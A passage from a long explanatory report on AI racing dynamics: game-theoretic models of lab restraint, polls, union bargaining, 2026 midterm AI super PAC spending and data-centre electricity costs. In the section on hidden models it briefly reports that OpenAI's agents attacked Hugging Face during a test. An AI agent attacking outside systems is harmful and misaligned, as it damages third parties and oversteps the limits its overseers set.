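In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Public statements like those the four executives made in September 2026 could therefore help, if rivals believed them. At a hazard below 0.1, such statements would have no effect, because a firm would gain by racing even if its rival immediately did the same.

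In the pacing equilibrium, the leader also has to give up its lead. It slows down or pauses while the other firm races to catch up, and then both follow the threshold. A company that wanted to slow down mainly to stay ahead would not choose this kind of slowdown.

Pacing is also harder if firms start too late. With a hazard of 0.15 and the same discount rate, two equally capable firms that have already passed the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about one period. Otherwise, they prefer to keep racing and accept the danger. Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If *g* rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs would halve to 0.05 and 0.1, so pacing would become possible at a hazard of 0.08.

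### Hidden models and embedded evaluators

AI companies have models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival does not know how capable it is. A firm can race in secret for the whole lag and gain a lead that it keeps even after the rival responds. The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on the hazard. In the example it is:

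| Constant hazard per period | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 1.1 periods |
| 0.15 | 3.1 periods |
| 0.18 | 7.1 periods |
| 0.20 or more | Any |

Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before their release, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But under the White House Accord, a company's evaluator reports to the company's own board, so rivals learn nothing they could respond to. They would learn more from a public statement on whether the company was keeping to a stated pace. The statement need not reveal how the company's models work, but companies would have to check that it did not add to their antitrust risk.

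The lag may matter more in practice than in the model, where unreleased AI systems are harmless and cannot speed up research. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so AI systems can be dangerous before release. If a company used an unreleased system to help build its successor, its secret lead would also grow faster, and rivals would have less time to catch it cheating.

More transparency does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that stopping is permanent and that each firm suspects its rival may be unwilling to ever stop. Faster news makes it safer to stop first, because a reasonable rival will soon follow, but it also makes it safer to keep racing until the rival has stopped. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. The two could still stop at the same moment if news of a stop took more than about 2.3 periods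 to arrive on average. If it took between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each would rather wait for proof, so both would race until disaster. If it took less than 0.6 periods, stopping would work again. An 8% chance is enough only because the example assumes an extreme hazard, with disaster arriving after one period of racing on average. But a small improvement in monitoring could still make things worse.

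### Where the assumptions may fail

Nobody knows where the safety threshold is. A company that thinks today's models are well below it may speed up in good faith, while a rival that thinks the threshold is lower sees this as cheating. One of Fudenberg and Koh's strategies for sustaining pacing is to race forever once any company departs from it, so an honest disagreement could end the restraint permanently. A shared test of dangerous abilities would reduce this problem if companies accepted the result even when it went against them.

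The assumption that disaster ends both firms' profits fits human extinction but not most cyberattacks. If each disaster cut profits by a tenth, it would deter the firms only a tenth as much. A hazard of 0.15 would then have the same effect as one of 0.015, far below the 0.1 needed for pacing. Harm to the public does not affect the firms' choices in the model. Restraint would be easier if executives cared about that harm or courts made companies pay for it.

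Companies may also disagree about the danger, and restraint then depends on the least worried company at the frontier. Suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.15 and the other believes it is 0.05. The second firm values racing together at 6.7 times its current profit and pacing together at 5 times, so it will race. The first firm's estimate of 0.15 is too low to justify slowing down alone, so it races too.

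Slowing down without a law is harder when more companies compete. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs competing for a commercial prize during the period between AI that automates coding and AI that outperforms the best human scientists. In the model, each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable, and considers only the part of the added danger that it bears itself. With more labs, that part is smaller and there are more rivals to take the prize from.

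| Labs | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one of three labs cut its share to 0.06%, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve.

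These figures are illustrative, since the 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would choose 50%. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, but each lab in that model chooses its share once and cannot react if another cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of such a reaction sustains pacing. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* for a limit on the race also works with more than two firms if every firm can see immediately when another stops, but additional firms are a bigger obstacle when nobody can monitor them all.

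Companies could find it easier to hold back if rivals can copy their advances cheaply, because they then gain less from being first. If cheap copying reduced *α* in the earlier example from 0.4 to 0.3, the cutoffs would fall to 0.05 and 0.15. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their capability research immediately, since none could get ahead. Real companies, however, publish late and keep much of their work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

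Copying also brings more companies to the frontier. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. But a company that only copies does not advance the frontier. The danger comes from copiers that go on to overtake the leaders, so a slowdown would last only if they joined it.

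### Models in which racing always wins

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion by comparing the first company to deploy a very powerful AI with the second. Suppose deployment costs 10, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each company 1,000. If there is no disaster, the first company gets the entire prize, worth 100. The first company can then expect to lose 130 and the second 200, so each wants to be first even though it expects a loss. Doubling the cost of the disaster adds 200 to both expected losses, so going first is still better by 70.

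A company that considers itself safer has even more reason to hurry. If its rival's AI would have a 30% chance of causing disaster, coming second means an expected loss of 300, and the advantage of going first rises to 170. The worse the company thinks a disaster would be, the larger this advantage becomes. Tan argues that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified racing this way.

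The result depends on leaving out the possibility that both companies wait, which would give each a payoff of zero. Tan argues that the race has already begun, so a company must assume its rival will deploy. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice before a race starts. According to Tan, they find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Like Tan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms will race at an expected loss, but only when the market exceeds a certain size.

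Fudenberg and Koh's model better describes companies that release one AI system after another, because each has time to see what the others have done and respond. Tan's model fits better if one company is about to deploy a system that would decide the race before anyone could react. Voluntary restraint is therefore more likely to work early in the race, but the danger may then be too small for companies to want to hold back.

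Sharing the prize could help at the late stage. If the second company in Tan's example received 40% of the prize, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to 6, and an equal split would eliminate it. But the companies would have to trust the winner to pay, and a company powerful enough to win might be hard to hold to its promise.

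## What do voters and workers want, and why has it not slowed AI?

If competing companies will not slow down on their own, a law could make them. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Yet no federal law limits how fast companies may develop AI.

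### How solid is the majority?

Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too quickly before the Hugging Face attack and the executives' calls for a slower pace in summer 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) puts the share at 63% in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. The summer's events may not have made this opinion much more common. Small differences between these polls mean little because the questions differed. Pew, for example, let people answer "not sure", and 16% did.

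Agreement between the parties looks less solid. At the end of May, YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump rejected the companies' calls for regulation ten days before AP-NORC began interviewing, and some Republicans may have followed his lead. The change of pollster could also explain part of the wider gap. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows a similar divide that month on a related question, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling AI's risks very serious.

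Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys of general feelings about AI. More people were negative than positive in all five, though the numbers varied considerably with the wording. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% chose it, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Roser also cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Jobs cause as much concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the youngest adults were the most pessimistic. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had improved for two years before worsening in 2026, especially among young adults, who have also seen the clearest fall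 in hiring.

The United States has the leading AI companies, but its public is among the more reluctant about AI. In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative, according to Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that 35% of Americans think AI's effect on society today is negative and 10% think it is positive, while most see a mixture.

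### Why a majority can have little effect on an election

People who think AI is moving too fast may want different remedies. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of respondents, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*). Someone with that view might want only better privacy rules. Few surveys ask directly about slowing AI, but one from 2023 did, and it found broad support for slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Support for these measures was higher among people who trusted the government and lower among people who trusted AI companies.

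A voter may also support a slowdown without voting for it. Suppose 64 of every 100 voters want slower AI, but only two would switch candidates to get it. Another three want fast growth in their town or their pension fund, and would switch to protect it. A candidate who wants to win will side with the three. An issue's weight in an election depends on how many votes it changes, which political scientists call its salience. Survey questions about whether AI is moving too fast do not measure salience.

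Polls that ask only about AI don't measure how much voters care about it compared with other issues. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents didn't have to weigh controlling AI against concerns such as grocery prices. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Data centres were an exception in some places, because they gave voters something nearby to oppose.

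People who want to vote for slower AI may not know which party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither. This distrust also makes it harder to win support for regulation, since Bullock and colleagues found that such support rises with trust in government.

### Does fear of losing a job make people want slower AI?

Polls cannot easily show whether fear of unemployment makes people want slower AI, because anxious people may differ from others in many ways. Survey experiments avoid this problem because researchers give information about automation to a randomly chosen group and compare its answers with the other participants' answers.

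Studies conflict on whether worry about losing jobs to technology changes people's policy views. According to Bullock and colleagues, Heinrich and Witko found that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) describes three experiments in which information about automation convinced American workers that it threatened jobs but did not change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), by Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, found that workers in Spain who were worried about technology showed little extra demand for compensating people who lose from it, but tended to favour slowing it down.

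These findings are consistent with each other if people who fear for their jobs would rather keep them than be compensated for losing them. That could explain why Zhang found no extra support for welfare. However, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) cites research in which workers at risk from automation did favour compensation, though not necessarily spending on skills. Zhang and the Spanish team also collected their data before most people had used a chatbot. Fear for jobs probably increases demand for slower AI, but nobody has shown that the effect is large.

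### What politicians say about AI and work

Chueri and Törnberg examined how politicians are responding. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and searched them in many languages for passages on AI and work. They then used a language model, whose coding they validated, to classify whether each speaker treated AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted to do about it.

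| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, a public AI strategy | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Rights for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, education | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Politicians thus mention helping AI spread more than twice as often as restricting it. The 21.8% figure for restriction overstates support for a slowdown, because it includes speeches in which politicians asked only for workers to have a say in how their employer uses AI. Speeches on AI and work made up less than 1% of all speeches even in 2026.

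Conservative, liberal and Christian-democratic parties mostly present AI as an opportunity. Radical-left parties see a threat and are the clearest advocates of restriction. Greens divide evenly between regulation and investment, and social democrats see about as much threat as opportunity but lean towards investment. Radical-right parties side with the mainstream right on AI instead of presenting it as a danger to their voters, even though earlier research linked exposure to automation with support for such parties. Workers who fear AI and vote for the radical right are therefore supporting parties that want more of it.

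Parliamentary speeches suggest that few parties are competing for voters who want AI to slow down. They are weaker evidence about policy, because a ministry could draft restrictions while parliament talks about investment.

### What unions have asked for and won

Most large unions have asked for control over how employers use AI, which affects adoption but not the development of frontier models. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, set out a programme that included stronger bargaining rights and limits on AI surveillance at work. The programme did not call for a halt to training new models.

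Unions have won most where a strike would quickly cost employers a lot. After a 148-day strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract that bars Hollywood studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay when studios make digital copies of performers. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their next contract kept a ban on fully automated terminals. In Las Vegas, the Culinary Union won severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for members who lose their jobs to new technology. Unions can therefore win compensation through bargaining, even though parliaments hardly discuss it.

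Legislation has been harder to win. The Teamsters, who represent many lorry drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a trained person in heavy self-driving lorries, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

These contracts help people who already have a union job, and only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union. Unions also have conflicting interests, because the AI that runs in data centres threatens some members' jobs, while building the centres gives construction workers years of employment. All this fits Olson's theory, since a better contract benefits a union's own members, while the benefits of slower frontier AI development would be spread over workers everywhere.

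### When nobody knows who will win

Uncertainty can also stop people from supporting a change that would help them. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Imagine 100 voters, 49 of whom know that a change will bring them 5 each. Among the other 51, two will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1, but nobody knows who the lucky two are. Each of the 51 therefore expects

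*(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76.*

All 51 vote no, so the change fails by 51 votes to 49, even though 51 of the 100 voters would have gained from it and the group as a whole would have been 206 better off. If a government had imposed the change anyway, those 51 winners would have learned that they gained and would vote to keep it.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a change that hurts most of them, but this mistake does not last as long. Suppose 49 of 100 voters know they will lose 1 each. Of the other 51, ten will gain 10 each and 41 will lose 1 each, but none of them knows who will gain. The 51 expect to gain 1.16 on average, so the change passes. Afterwards, the 90 people who lost vote to repeal it. Uncertainty therefore favours the status quo, because voters can undo a change that hurts most of them but may never try one that would help most of them.

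Suppose 49 of 100 voters already earn more because of AI, and the other 51 are office workers who cannot tell whether it will assist them or replace them. In a referendum on faster AI, the office workers would vote no. But companies can train a better model without a referendum, so the office workers' doubts matter only where faster progress needs public approval, such as a permit for a data centre or an act of Congress.

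A law to slow AI does need approval, so the same arithmetic can work against it. Suppose that 49 of 100 voters are illustrators, translators and others who are sure that a cap on training would protect 5 units of their income. Of the other 51, two would keep jobs they would otherwise lose, and 49 would each lose 1 unit through smaller pensions or later medical treatments. Again, none of the 51 knows which group they are in, so each expects to lose on average and votes no. The cap fails, even though it would have made 51 of the 100 voters better off.

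This second application is weaker than the first because a no vote in Fernandez and Rodrik's model leaves everyone where they were, whereas voting against a cap on AI would not keep today's jobs as they are. People who see slower AI as a way to preserve the present might support it for the same reason that voters in the model resist reform, which could help explain the polls. Under this model, support for a slowdown therefore depends largely on whether voters see it as a new policy or as keeping what they have.

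A promise to repay anyone who loses would solve the problem in the first example, at a cost of 49, because the 51 uncertain voters would have nothing to fear. But once the change passed, the 51 winners could outvote the losers and stop the payments, so cautious voters might not believe the promise.

### Congress, the president and the states

Even if a majority in Congress wanted to slow AI, the Senate's rules or the president could block a bill to do so. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but Trump's term runs until January 2029. Until then, a law to slow AI needs either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

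The parties differ more in Congress than among voters. Newsweek scored every member from 1 for a sceptic to 5 for a booster (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Scores on AI policy as a whole followed party lines less clearly, so a bill on testing dangerous models might attract support that a moratorium on data centres would not.

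Veto points have also stopped the industry's allies. Many AI companies and investors want Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that one national standard is easier to follow than fifty. An override with no federal rules in its place would remove most of the binding restrictions American developers face. In July 2025 a budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. His executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needs judges or Congress to agree.

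This stalemate lets states act while the federal government does not. It also makes a deal possible. Companies might accept federal safety rules in return for a federal override of state laws, and supporters of regulation might agree if the rules were strong enough.

### Growth and share prices

A government may avoid slowing AI even if no lobbyist asks it to. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position because officials depend on companies to invest. If investment falls, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Officials know this, so they treat companies favourably even when no company threatens them.

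AI investment has given the American government a strong reason of this kind. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of that year, though it made up only about 4% of the economy. The 92% figure probably overstates how much growth depended on AI. Furman noted that without AI, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have encouraged other investment. Much of the equipment is also imported, and imports do not add to domestic output.

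Investment adds to growth only when it rises, which makes a government's position harder. Suppose AI investment goes up by $200 billion in a year and companies spend half of that on imports. The other $100 billion adds about 0.3 percentage points of growth in a $30 trillion economy. If investment then stays at the new level, it adds nothing the following year. If it falls back by $200 billion, it takes 0.3 points off. A rule that merely stopped AI companies from increasing their spending could therefore reduce growth, even if the data centres were still fully used.

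Share prices work in a similar way and respond sooner. As Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes, tech shares have surged since Trump took office, so any voter who owns them, even through an index fund, has gained. But a wealthy minority owns most shares.

Chueri and Törnberg's analysis of speeches offers some support for Lindblom's argument. After adjusting for party family, country and year, they found that governing parties were more likely to describe AI as an opportunity and favour investment, while opposition parties were more likely to describe it as a threat and favour regulation. Democrats may therefore become less interested in restraining AI if they win the presidency and become responsible for growth.

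### Who paid for the AI campaigns?

Lobbyists meet legislators and their staff, give them arguments and often suggest wording for bills. AI companies have expanded this work quickly, with OpenAI's disclosed federal lobbying spending rising from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic lobbies for safety rules, so not all of this lobbying is meant to speed up AI. A company's disclosures also don't show whether its lobbying changed anyone's mind.

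In 2026 the industry also spent heavily on elections through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections. The two networks disagree mainly about how to regulate AI, and neither lobbies for ordinary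 people who want it to slow down.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $170 million, and some accounts of the election add the two together. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, finds that the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. But more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio's Senate race, which is not evidence about AI.

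### The races where AI money was large

The most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, a safe Democratic seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, by Stan's account. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or about two-fifths of everything they spent on primaries.

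Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports. Leading the Future thus defeated Bores but got another supporter of regulation. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an AI safety campaign group, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash lifted his campaign to within a few thousand votes of winning. The publicity may well have helped, but Public First's $15 million might have helped too.

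By November both networks had become more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table below shows AI money in the competitive races that White lists and excludes cryptocurrency spending. White puts AI money in South Carolina at nearly $4.1 million, while Stan gives $4.8 million.

| Race | AI money | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
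| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
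| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her in the general election, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary, from Public First | Pete Ricketts (Republican) |
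| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Josh Turek (Democrat) |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican), from Alliance for a Better Future | Adam Hamilton (Democrat) |

In Colorado, Rutinel also had $977,000 of help in the primary from a group that campaigns mainly for AI regulation. A cryptocurrency billionaire funds the group, so the two kinds of money can be hard to separate.

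The networks did far better in safe seats. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats where its candidates were expected to win. Earlier in the year, CNBC counted 25 primary wins and one loss among the 28 candidates the group had backed, with two primaries still to come. In Texas, it spent $500,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who already had Trump's endorsement, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). When a group backs favourites, a high success rate is weak evidence that its spending helped. If 26 candidates each have a 95% chance of winning without help, about 25 of them will win.

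### Did the money fail?

The defeats in November show that a few million dollars could not save a candidate in a bad year for the candidate's party. They are poor evidence that voters punished candidates backed by AI money. A Democrat won every race in the table except Nebraska's, where the Republican's main opponent was an independent. Public First's Republican in Alabama and Leading the Future's in South Carolina both lost, so party explains the results better than attitudes to AI do. Wealthy donors with other interests also did badly. Gioino (2026), in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that Elon Musk's choice lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races.

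AI may still have contributed to the Democrats' success. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and Chow reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. But election results do not show why people voted as they did. Separating the effect of AI from that of prices, Trump and other factors would require detailed surveys of the same voters before and after the campaign.

The losses also do not show that the money had no effect. Spending $4 million could have moved the vote by one percentage point in a race that the candidate still lost by three. Comparing races with and without AI money does not settle whether it worked, because the groups chose where to spend. If they spend most on candidates at risk of losing, the money will appear to cause defeats. Rouhandeh, for example, attributes Graham's unusually large sum to an industry desperate to keep its allies.

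Election results also don't show when a legislator quietly drops an AI bill for fear of $8 million in hostile advertising. Leading the Future copied the cryptocurrency industry's strategy of building up a large fund and making an example of opponents so that other politicians would avoid the subject. The New York primary probably weakened that threat by making Bores famous, and in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, and the next Congress's votes on AI will test its influence better than the midterms did.

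Some of the industry's money was never likely to decide a race. According to White's newsletter, Citation Needed, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who lead the two parties in the House, each received more than $100,000 in direct contributions from donors linked to AI companies. Both held safe seats, but the gifts make sense if the donors want a hearing from whoever controls the House.

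## Why has local resistance to data centres gained ground?

Congress has passed no law to slow AI, but many local governments have blocked or paused data centres. KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) reports that almost 500 American towns, cities and counties had a ban or moratorium on data centres by October 2026. By 4 November, voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres that year, and 46 of the results favoured tighter controls, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026).

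### What the host community gets

A data centre can pay a lot of tax, but it employs few people once it opens. In a 2024 study, Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found that a typical data centre building needed about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 afterwards. In five counties and cities with established data centres, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centre equipment cost $928 million in 2023, so a county can profit from a building that the rest of the state helps to subsidise.

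The tax revenue benefits the whole county, while the people next door put up with the hum of cooling fans, the exhaust from backup generators and the loss of open land. Water use is another common complaint. The Virginia commission found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building, but a few used far more.

### How a data centre changes other people's bills

Much of a power grid costs the same to run however much electricity people use. A large new customer can lower other customers' bills by sharing those fixed costs, or raise them by needing new equipment that everyone helps to pay for. Suppose 100,000 households pay $80 million a year for their local grid, or $800 each, and a data centre then needs new lines and substations that cost another $30 million a year. What households pay depends on the deal:

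| Arrangement | Data centre pays | Households pay | Change per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the upgrade | $15 million | $95 million | $150 more |
| Data centre pays for the whole upgrade | $30 million | $80 million | None |
| Data centre also pays $10 million towards the old grid | $40 million | $70 million | $100 less |
| Data centre closes early and owes nothing | Nothing | $110 million | $300 more |

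To guard against early closure, states including Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought minimum bills or long contracts from large new customers, as Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) note in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*

Households may also pay more for the electricity itself. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available in a future year. Every station gets the same price, so when data centres push it up, customers pay more for old stations as well as new ones. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) shows the price rising from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $269.92 for the year after. In July 2026 PJM bought 138,318 megawatts for 2028–29 at $325, a temporary cap, for a total of $16.4 billion. Techstrong IT reports that the price would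 have been $554.72 without the cap, which would have brought the total to about $28 billion for the same capacity.

PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in capacity auction costs to data centres. They account for nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). In the December 2025 auction, the monitor linked $6.5 billion to data centres, including $6.2 billion for ones that companies had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. If companies cancel those projects, customers will have paid to keep power stations available for demand that never arrived.

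The effect on today's bills is smaller. Utility Dive (2026) reports that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale price through these auctions between January and July 2026. If utilities passed this on evenly, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $9 more each month. But the wholesale price rose by $37 from a year earlier, so this charge can account for at most 28% of the rise. The monitor's figure leaves out any effect of data centres on transmission costs and on the price of energy itself.

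Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, blame PJM more than data centres. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that its errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the data-centre industry. Their explanation is still compatible with the monitor's, because a badly designed auction can make each new data centre more expensive for everyone else.

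### Why the studies disagree

Watten and colleagues find that data centres made household electricity slightly cheaper. In their main estimate, for 2015 to 2024, a state with 10% more data-centre capacity had residential prices about 0.4% lower. Comparing states directly could mislead, because companies prefer to build where they expect power to stay cheap. The study therefore estimates the effect using the length of interstate highway that the government planned in each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables tend to follow those highways and data centres follow the cables, but today's electricity prices could not have influenced the 1947 plans.

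The size of the effect is uncertain. It halves when the study uses only data from 2019 onward, and almost disappears when the study compares the same states over time. States with long highways may also have unusual grids, even after adjusting for population and income. Two of the study's three economists work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electric utilities. Still, the study is good evidence against the claim that data centres had already raised household rates across the country by 2024.

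However, new data centres could raise household electricity bills in Texas. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) simulate developers building all 371 projects they have announced in the state, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, household electricity costs 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or about $20 a month for a home using 1,200 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices cause 68% of the increase and transmission charges cause the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on the year's weather. Developers probably won't build everything they announce, but building only a quarter of the projects would still cause 60% of the rise in wholesale prices, so cancelling some of them might save households less than they expect.

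Both results can be right. For most of the years that Watten and colleagues studied, American electricity demand hardly grew, so data centres could help pay for a grid that already had spare capacity. Their data also end before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. They warn that equipment shortages could reverse their result, and the wait for a new gas turbine is now up to seven years. A data centre is more likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity and to raise them where it needs new power stations that take years to build.

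### What "paying the full cost" would cover

In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build or buy the new generating capacity their data centres need and to pay for upgrades to the grid, whether or not they use the power. In the example above, keeping these promises would spare households the extra $150 or $300 a year.

Most of the increase in the Texas model comes through wholesale prices, so a pledge that covered only lines and substations would miss it. New generation would help if it opened on time and close enough to the data centre. When Zhou and colleagues allow gas plants beside the data centres, the increase in household costs falls from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. The pledge is also voluntary, so customers whose bills rise anyway may be unable to enforce it.

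PJM's monitor has proposed binding rules that would require new data centres to bring their own generation or buy power separately on 15-year contracts, according to BTW Media. Existing customers would then no longer compete with them in the same auction. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it took data centres out of its demand forecast (Howland, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, 2026).

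The companies can object that a new factory or a million electric cars would also raise the price, yet their owners don't have to hold a separate auction. The monitor would presumably answer that data centres add more demand and add it faster. According to Howland's *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (2026), PJM expects data-centre demand to grow by as much as 70 gigawatts by 2038 and says its plan to fill the capacity shortfall will work only if states protect households from the cost.

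### Why neighbours organise

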